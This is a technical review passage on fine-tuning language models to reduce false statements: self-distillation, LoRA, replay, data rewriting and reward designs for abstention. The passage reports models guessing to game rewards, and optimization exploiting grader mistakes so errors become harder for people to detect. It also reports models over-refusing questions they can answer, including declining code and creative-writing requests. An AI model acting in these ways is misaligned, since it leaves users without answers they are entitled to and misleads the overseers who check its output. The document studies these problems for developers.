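### If the model only needs a skill

Early stopping is the easiest remedy, because the developer only has to save checkpoints and keep one from before the model has learned many unknown facts. It helps less if the skill takes longer to learn, and some of the harm can come quickly. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained two models for only three epochs on long, human-written answers. Removing the claims least familiar to each model from this training data still made the model's later answers more accurate in all 32 comparisons.

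Removing unknown examples before training gives better protection. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, it kept accuracy on held-out known facts stable. But the developer has to sort the dataset first, and the model can still lose accuracy on weakly known facts. Dang and colleagues tested KnownPatch, which adds known facts late in training. It takes less work because the developer only has to find a small set of known facts instead of sorting the whole dataset.

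Training only the attention layers needs no sorting at all. Kaplan and colleagues froze different parts of Qwen 2.5-1.5B and trained the rest on the same mixture of facts:

| Parameters updated | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Two of the three feed-forward matrices | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
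| The remaining feed-forward matrix | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

Held-out accuracy falls as the model learns more of the unknown facts, whichever parameters are trained. Attention-only training therefore seems to protect old facts by keeping the model from learning new ones. The model also learned the format slightly less well this way, getting 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts instead of 99.0%.

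An appendix to the paper states that updating a single matrix in the attention block prevents forgetting, but updating the whole block doesn't. The reported figures don't support this, since updating the whole block preserved held-out facts at least as well as updating any single matrix. A developer who tries the method should still check held-out facts during training.

### If the model has to learn new facts

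Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts but penalizes it for changing its other predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the format. They save a frozen copy, called the teacher, and continue training the model, now called the student, on known and unknown facts together. The loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_t^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{student}}\bigr)$$

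Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Both distributions use the temperature $\tau$. The main experiment used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

The two terms conflict on a new fact, but the model can still learn it. Suppose the reference answer for Bergadena is Greece, and the teacher gives Italy 40%, Spain 30%, Greece 10% and all other countries 20%. Cross-entropy alone is lowest when Greece has 100%. With $\lambda = 1$ and, for simplicity, $\tau = 1$, the combined loss is lowest when Greece has $(1 + 0.10)/2 = 55\%$ and every other country has half the probability the teacher gave it. Greece becomes the top answer, and Italy stays ahead of Spain. But a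 program sampling from these probabilities would name the wrong country 45% of the time, so the developer should test new facts at the sampling temperature users will get.

With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out known facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points below with ordinary training. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, only 1.2 points less than with ordinary training. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B kept about 95% accuracy on held-out facts with self-distillation, compared with 85–86% with ordinary training.

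Penalizing changes to the weights instead of the predictions helped much less. Three such methods left held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%, while self-distillation left it at 91%. In a separate test with city-like names, a penalty on only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked nearly as well as the full penalty, while a penalty on 76 random tokens did not help. The benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers.

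Kaplan and colleagues also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the general instruction dataset:

| Training | Answers an AI judge preferred, epoch 4 | Held-out known facts, final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The pattern matches the controlled experiment, but the test had only 229 factual questions. The gap between ordinary training and self-distillation is about 13 questions, or 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples. The judge's scores are also noisy, since they varied by about a point between evaluations of the same base model.

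### LoRA, restatement and replay

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves memory. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction, so that $W = W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few parameters. In Kaplan and colleagues' comparison, LoRA raised final held-out accuracy only from 78.0% to 83.4%, although one might expect such a small correction to preserve old facts.

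Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts. For each new fact, they added either known facts or rewordings of the question. They then scored how many of about 21,000 facts had slipped into a less securely known category. These are the results for 3,000 new facts:

| Added for each new fact | New facts learned | Score for slipped facts |
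|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 0.235 |
| One known fact | 92% | 0.202 |
| Ten known facts | 48% | 0.149 |
| One rewording | 97% | 0.230 |
| Ten rewordings | 99% | 0.253 |

The better evidence of protection comes from adding one known fact per new one, which lowered the score in every run with ten or more new facts, though sometimes only slightly. Adding ten known facts per new one appeared to protect the model most, but that model learned fewer than half of the new facts, which would reduce the damage anyway. Ten additions of either kind also tended to lower accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic subjects.

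Rewording helped the model learn new facts faster but did little to protect the facts it already knew. The study couldn't show whether rewording makes new facts easier to use, because its test questions were the same as its training questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with varied biographies suggests that it does, but their models read the biographies in pre-training, so the benefit for a short fine-tuning run is less certain. A developer who has to teach new facts should write each one in several ways and test it with a question that isn't in the training data.

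Replay mixes old material into the new training data. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, taught base models 2,000 pairs of random strings until they could recall every pair, then trained them on other facts. Accuracy on the pairs fell to 13.5% on average. Replaying a tenth of the pairs during the second stage raised it to 41.6%. The replayed pairs can account for only 10 of those percentage points, so the models probably still had many of the others stored.

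Adding unrelated text worked even better. Accuracy reached 53.2% when the researchers added random word sequences in the first stage and general text in the second. But a developer who starts from an existing model can't change how it learned its facts, and adding general text in the second stage alone gave an accuracy of only 27.8%. When the second dataset was chat, code or mathematics, adding general text lowered accuracy on the pairs from 38.9% to 29.8%.

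Developers also rarely have a model's original pre-training data. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) finds replay crucial when further pre-training adds new facts, and notes that the old data can be either stored or generated. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) has the model generate its own replay examples. This eliminated forgetting in a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn, including sorting and addition. In a language test, a KL penalty on the replayed text led to the least forgetting.

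### When to use retrieval instead

With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to memorize the facts. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or further pre-training a better way to add knowledge than supervised fine-tuning, which they consider a poor one. Retrieval is usually the better choice for facts that change, such as fees and visa rules, and for answers that users need to check against a source. It also suits rare facts, which a model is unlikely to have learned well.

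Pletenev and colleagues note that retrieval has drawbacks. It needs an external collection, the search adds delay, and related but irrelevant passages can mislead the model, even about well-known subjects. For a study-abroad adviser, it makes sense to keep deadlines and visa rules in a database and use fine-tuning for tone and format.

### Rewriting ordinary instruction data

Deleting every example that contains an unknown fact would waste much of an ordinary instruction dataset, because one long answer can contain many claims. Becker and colleagues' main method, Recall Rewrite, edits the answers instead. It first queries the base model ten times about each factual claim, as described earlier, to find the unknown ones. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the answer without those claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

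Processing all 3,468 examples for Qwen3-4B cost about $44. The average answer shrank from 18.5 claims to 16.5, and 302 answers became refusals. One original answer included the correct claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model generated 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewritten answer leaves out the 85% figure.

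Becker and colleagues compared this with three other methods. FLAME, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the reference answers to factual questions with the base model's own answers. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answers but checks them against Wikipedia and removes unsupported claims. UNIT-cut, from Wu and colleagues, keeps the original answers but removes the quarter of claims the model is most uncertain about.

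To measure uncertainty, UNIT-cut looks at the tokens the model might have used instead of each token in a claim. For each position, it computes

$$c = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives that have the same meaning or contradict the claim}}$$

It then multiplies these values over the whole claim and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the claim is that a chemist "was born in 1911", and the model gives "1911" a probability of 45%, "1913" 30% and "Aarhus" 25%. "Aarhus" would start a different claim, so it doesn't count. That makes $c$ 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. If the other tokens are certain, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. Unlike the ordinary loss, this measure doesn't penalize a model for being unsure which detail comes next.

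The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 500 biographies and 500 WildHalu names. The supported share leaves out refusals.

| Training answers | Biographies: supported share | Supported claims | Refusals | WildHalu: supported share | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 |
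| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 |

FLAME didn't help, probably because the base model's answers contain its own errors. Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, but UNIT-cut loses far fewer supported claims. In the biographies, UNIT-cut reduced unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 6,100 with almost no loss of supported ones.

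Wu and colleagues found a larger trade-off in their own tests. When they trained Llama 3.1-8B on a large set of detailed answers, UNIT-cut raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 50% to 71%, but an AI judge rated the answers less informative. They also tried keeping every claim and training the model to list its uncertain claims after each answer. These lists identified false claims only slightly better than chance.

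Recall Rewrite's 20-point gain on biographies is partly due to which people the model refused to write about. For the 248 people both models wrote about, the model trained on the original answers averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, while the one trained on the rewritten answers averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims therefore rose from about 49% to 56%, a much smaller gain. The average score on four benchmarks of general skills fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9.

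### Varying only the share of known claims

The methods in that comparison differ in other ways besides how much unknown knowledge they remove. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a test that changed only the mix of known and unknown claims among those that required knowledge. They kept the prompts, the training settings and the number of refusals (302) the same.

| Known claims in training answers | Biographies: supported share | Supported claims | Refusals |
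|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but the first refused to write 214 biographies and the last only four. Examples of refusing seem to have little effect if the other answers train the model to guess. Accuracy was also almost the same at 0% and 50%, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little.

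This is the best evidence that unknown claims in ordinary instruction data cause false statements, though it covers one model and one dataset. The number of claims per training answer also varied, from 12.6 to 16.5, because unknown claims were scarcer.

### Reducing the loss's pressure on doubtful facts

A developer can also keep a doubtful claim but limit how confidently the model learns it. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, do this by adding a penalty on tokens that state facts. Their method gives each sentence a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1, and a sentence that depends on a riskier one takes on its score. In simplified notation, the loss is

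$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{fact tokens}} g_t\, r_t\,\bigl[-\log(1-p_t)\bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary loss, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of fact tokens, $r_t$ is the risk and $p_t$ is the probability of the reference token. The switch $g_t$ is 1 only if the reference token is the model's top choice and would remain so after its probability shrinks by the factor $1 - r_t$.

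The ordinary loss pushes $p_t$ toward 1, while the penalty grows without limit as $p_t$ approaches 1. If one token in five states a fact, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the risk is 0.3, the two terms balance at a probability of about 87%. But a token with a risk of 1 always fails the switch's second condition, because the factor reduces its probability to zero. So under the published formula, the model learns completely unsupported claims through the ordinary loss alone.

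PRISM raised three models' average scores on three factual tests by 0.5, 2.8 and 1.4 points, without lowering their average on general benchmarks. But two of the factual tests supplied retrieved passages with each question, and the other checked answers against a reference text, so the results are weak evidence about facts the model has to recall from memory. The 0.5-point gain could also be noise, since changing $\lambda$ moved the same model's score by similar amounts with no clear trend.

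### Training on "I don't know"

Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment showed that abstention labels work if they match the questions the model can't answer. A developer can find those questions in the dataset and replace their reference answers with "I don't know". If some of these labels are wrong, the model also learns to refuse questions it could have answered.

Recall Rewrite's training data contained 302 refusals, many of them doubtful. For 114 of them, the base model's knowledge covered at least three-quarters of the claims in the original answer that required knowledge, and for seven it covered all of them. Many of the 114 refusals replaced code. The tuned model later refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. It also declined to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although the model trained on the original answers made 21 claims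 about the drug, all of them correct.

When the training data contained 100 refusals instead of 302, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252. Its supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's. A developer can adjust the model's caution by changing the number of refusals, but should check each setting on held-out known facts.

Fine-tuning on data without abstentions can make a model stop declining questions. The Llama model in Pletenev and colleagues' study originally declined 15% of the test questions. After LoRA training on just ten new facts, it declined none, and adding known facts to the training data barely helped. Even a developer who only wants to add facts should therefore include some questions the model can't answer, with abstentions as the reference answers.

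Huang and colleagues proposed a related method, SEAL, in 2025. It adds a special rejection token to the vocabulary and uses the token's probability as a warning while the model generates text. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, SEAL improved the average factual score for only one of three models.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it preserves | What it costs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
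| Early stopping | Most old facts, if the model learns the skill quickly | Frequent testing; most new facts | Fairly strong, but the right stopping point varies |
| Removing unknown examples | Well-known facts | Sorting; possibly weakly known facts | Strong for short questions |
| Attention-only training | Old facts and most of the skill | Nearly all new facts | Moderate: one small model |
| Self-distillation | Old facts, while the model learns new ones | Extra computation; possibly less certain new answers | Moderate: three models, one research group |
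| LoRA | Slightly more old facts than full training | Abstentions, unless the data includes them | Moderate: two studies |
| Replay | Some old facts | Longer training | Mixed: results depend on the data |
| Varied restatement | Access to new facts from differently worded questions | More writing; possibly more forgetting | Strong in pre-training, weak in fine-tuning |
| Retrieval | Old facts, since the weights don't change | A document collection, delay and misleading passages | No direct comparison in the studies above |
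| UNIT-cut | Most supported claims | Some detail | Fairly strong: two research groups, three models |
| Recall Rewrite | General skills and a higher share of true claims | Many supported claims; unnecessary refusals | Moderate: two models, one dataset |
| PRISM | General skills | Labeling facts and risks | Weak for facts from memory |
| "I don't know" labels | The ability to abstain | Answers the model could have given | Strong for the effect on abstention, weaker for the best number of labels |

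## Replacing the loss with a reward

All the supervised methods above train the model to reproduce a reference answer. Instead, a developer can sample answers from the model, score each one as a whole, and train the model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

### Scoring the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a grader returns a reward $r(x, y)$. The usual objective, which *Only Say What You Know* also uses, is to maximize

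$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that copy. The grader can be an answer key, a program or another AI model.

Preference training starts with a person or an AI judge picking the better of two answers, over many pairs. The developer can train a reward model to predict those choices, or train the language model on them directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO).

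Scoring whole answers avoids several problems with cross-entropy. "The MCAT" and "Applicants need the MCAT" earn the same reward if the grader accepts both. The model's early mistakes count, because the grader reads text the model generated. "I don't know" can also score higher than a wrong answer, even if no reference answer contains it. But the result depends on what the reward measures. *TIAR* (2026) argues that training on human preferences favors a confident style at the expense of accuracy.

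### The price of abstaining

Kang and colleagues repeated their MMLU and TriviaQA experiments with reinforcement learning and gave the model a way to abstain. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other.

If a model answers and is right with probability $p$, its expected score is $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ points. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining for any $p$ above zero if abstaining scores −3, but only for $p$ above 60% if abstaining scores 0.

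The blind guess therefore changes with the reward. In the earlier birthplace example, where 40% of the correct answers were Portugal, always answering "Portugal" scores −1 point on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

The trained models behaved as predicted. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost points for abstaining made more random guesses, and the other model abstained more often. Both still favored the correct answer on familiar questions.

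### Right-or-wrong rewards

Many reasoning models learn from a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models this way on about 40,000 mathematics problems, then tested the models on problems with no answer. On one set of these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined at most 1%.

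Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, and rewarding only refusals on those, raised Qwen's refusal rate from 8% to 85%. On unanswerable factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", the rate rose from 9% to 99%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model barely changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

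These results don't show whether the model still answers factual questions it can answer correctly. All the answerable test questions were about mathematics, so a model that declined every factual question would have done just as well. Reading the prompt is also enough to detect a number missing from a problem, but not a fact missing from the model's memory.

### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident. It trains the model with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

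Suppose a group has five wrong answers and three abstentions. The average reward is −0.625, so the abstentions, which score 0, are above average and become more probable. If abstentions also scored −1, the model would learn nothing from this group. In a group with four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is 0.25, so the abstentions become less probable.

The table shows average results for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions, without retrieved documents. In the third row, the reference answer was "I don't know" for every training question that the model had failed 256 times.

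| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward with 0 for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Compared with the untrained model, the last model gave 33 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only one fewer right answer. It abstained about as often as the model trained with "I don't know" labels but was right much more often, so the reward was better than the labels at teaching a model when to abstain.

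In a test with retrieved documents, training on fixed preference pairs with DPO barely changed the share of wrong answers, which went from 43.5% to 43.7%. Training with the TruthRL reward instead reduced it to 19.4%.

Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. These results are from the same test with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong |
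|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

Wei and colleagues call the middle setting the best because their score weighs right and wrong answers equally. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones per 100 questions. About 63% of the removed answers were right, so a developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right should prefer the higher reward.

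### When abstention spreads too far

The same reward can also make a model stop answering questions it knows. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. In one run with small batches, the model soon abstained on every question. They attribute this to the many early groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, each of which makes abstaining more likely. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

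KARL's reward for abstaining depends on whether any answer in the group is right. If at least one is right, an abstention scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, an abstention scores 1. In the first stage, half of the training questions use a right-or-wrong reward, so the model practices answering before it learns to abstain.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
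| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Reward with 0 for abstaining | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The right-or-wrong reward reduced wrong answers here because accuracy rose by more than abstentions fell. KARL gave 7.8 more right answers per 100 questions than the fixed reward for abstaining, but also 5.2 more wrong ones. About 60% of the extra answers were right, so KARL is the better choice only if the threshold for answering is below that. KARL also counts a lucky guess as knowledge, since one right answer in the group is enough to penalize abstaining.

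Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, showed that a model can stop answering questions it still knows the answers to. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering, measured across 500 held-out easy questions, fell from 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering, so that signal had caused it to stop answering the easy ones.

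The KL penalty pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior, but its effect weakens as the model stops answering, and so does the reward's. If the model answers with probability $\sigma$, both effects on the decision to answer are proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 when $\sigma$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $\sigma$ is 1%. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 updates.

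GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty, because it divides each answer's difference from the group's mean reward by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's scaled score is $-\sqrt{7}$ whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 to require 90% confidence may therefore get a threshold closer to 50%.

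During this collapse, the average reward rises toward zero because the model stops losing points, so the run appears to improve while coverage falls. A developer therefore needs to test the model on held-out known facts, just as in supervised training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, builds a similar check into training by reducing the reward for refusals when a batch contains too many.

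### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another way to avoid the collapse is to require an answer every time and train the model to state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. With accurate confidence the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

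The logarithmic score behind cross-entropy would not work in place of the Brier term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, would earn 0. The model could then increase its reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, which sometimes lacked the necessary information. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the new reward lowered calibration error from 37 points to 3, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other datasets, it lowered calibration error from 46 points to 21, so the model's confidence was still well off on unfamiliar tasks.

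The model still states false answers, with a low confidence beside them. To keep users from seeing those answers, the developer has to set a threshold and withhold any answer whose confidence falls below it. Che and colleagues recommend this approach because the model can't abstain during training, so it can't drift toward refusing everything.

### Graders that make mistakes

All these rewards assume that the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the effect of grading mistakes. Suppose, as before, that the grader fails a share $a$ of right answers and passes a share $b$ of wrong ones. If the mistakes are otherwise random, they shrink the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers to $1-a-b$ times its original size. A right-or-wrong reward still pushes the model in the correct direction, but more weakly.

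Random mistakes do more harm when the model can abstain, because an abstention scores 0 however bad the grader is. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{0.5 - b}{1 - a - b}$$

If a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1, and abstaining 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. Grading errors move this threshold. A grader that fails 30% of right answers but passes no wrong ones raises it to 71%. If the grader fails half of right answers, even a certain answer earns no more on average than abstaining. A grader that passes 30% of wrong answers but fails no right ones lowers the threshold to 29%, so the model learns to guess.

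One TruthRL experiment replaced the AI grader with simple matching rules. The model then abstained on nearly every question and, according to the reported scores, got almost none right. This is probably because the rules rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. Cross-entropy penalizes such answers too.

### Reward models that guess

Long answers rarely have an answer key, and checking every claim against a source is slow. Kang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict whether an answer is true, and found that these models also guess when an answer is unfamiliar. A reward model gave unfamiliar answers high scores, whether they were true or false, if the unfamiliar examples in its training data were all true, and low scores if those examples were all false.

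Scores that are too high do more damage, because they reward the model for inventing details. To avoid this, Kang and colleagues built what they call a conservative reward model. They had a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B write biographies and plot summaries, then used FActScore to add 2 points for each true claim and subtract 3 for each false one. They trained the reward model on these scores, starting from the same base model. Because the two models had the same gaps in knowledge, the claims unfamiliar to the reward model were mostly false, and it learned to score such claims low.

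The comparison model was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which could correctly state many facts that Llama could not. The training data therefore included high-scoring claims that were unfamiliar to Llama, and the comparison model overrated unfamiliar answers.

| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
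| Conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reward models led to similar numbers of true claims, so the improvement came from making fewer false ones. But FActScore both labeled the reward data and measured the result, so some of the gain could reflect FActScore's mistakes.

### What long-answer rewards leave out

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) avoids a learned reward model by searching for documents and giving a reward of 1 only if none of them contradicts the answer. This penalizes a wrong birth year that a document corrects, but not the earlier example of Ilse Brandt's Holm Medal, which no source mentions. Such claims are common, since the VeriScore searches described earlier left many claims undecided and contradicted very few.

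A model rewarded only for supported claims can score well by writing very little. The VeriScore-based reward that *Only Say What You Know* uses for comparison adds terms for detail and relevance to prevent this. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead lists the information a full answer should contain and rewards the model for covering it.

A single score also can't show which claim was false. If a biography has nine true claims and one invented award, the training method raises or lowers the probability of all ten together. To address this, *FARCA* (2026) checks each claim separately and traces it to the tokens that state it.

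### The OLMo 3 checkpoints

Most companies don't release the versions of a model from between training stages. OLMo 3 Instruct is an exception, and Becker and colleagues tested its 7-billion-parameter version after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. These are the results for 500 biographies:

| Stage | FActScore | Refusals | Supported share, refusals excluded | Supported claims |
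|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.7 | 9 | 30.7% | 4,638 |
| DPO | 66.3 | 200 | 45.7% | 5,230 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 229 | 51.8% | 4,860 |

FActScore more than doubles, but the 229 refusals, each counted as fully supported, contribute 45.8 of the final 72.4 points. Without the refusals, the supported share still rises by 21 points. Judging by the percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 to 4,500, while supported claims rose slightly.

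Even the supported share can rise without any gain in knowledge, because a model that refuses to write about the most obscure people is left with easier ones. On WildHalu, where the model refused at most 29 of 500 requests, the supported share hardly changed, going from 77.9% to 76.6% and then 78.5%. Much of the improvement on biographies therefore probably came from choosing when to answer. Recall Rewrite reached 82.7% on WildHalu from the same base model with supervised training alone.

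Nearly all the new refusals appeared after DPO, and the reinforcement learning stage didn't reverse them. Right-or-wrong rewards therefore don't always reduce refusals, which differs from what Shi and colleagues found. The stages used different data, so the results can't be attributed to the training method alone.

### Whether rewards solve the problem or move it

The best argument for rewards is that the grader only has to know the answers to the training questions. TruthRL trained on one dataset and reduced wrong answers on three others, so the model had learned something general about when to abstain. The result also held when different AI judges graded the answers, and the rate of wrong answers ranged from 18.2% to 20.2%. For short questions with a reliable answer key, a reward can remove most of the pressure to guess from cross-entropy training.

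The argument that rewards only move the problem into the grader is much stronger for long answers, because the grader has to judge claims that nobody has checked, and training favors any claim the grader wrongly accepts. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, cite evidence that optimizing a reward can leave errors that people find harder to detect. For questions about images, they penalized wrong answers more heavily when people had trouble checking them. Accuracy on the questions with hard-to-detect errors was 6 to 10 points higher than with a reward for accuracy alone.

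Suppose a model makes 100 false claims and the grader misses 10 of them. Training removes 80 of the 90 that the grader catches and none of the 10 it misses. Only 20 false claims remain, but the grader now misses half of them instead of a tenth. A developer who relies on the grader's error rate from before training would underestimate how many false claims are left, so people need to check a fresh sample of the trained model's answers.
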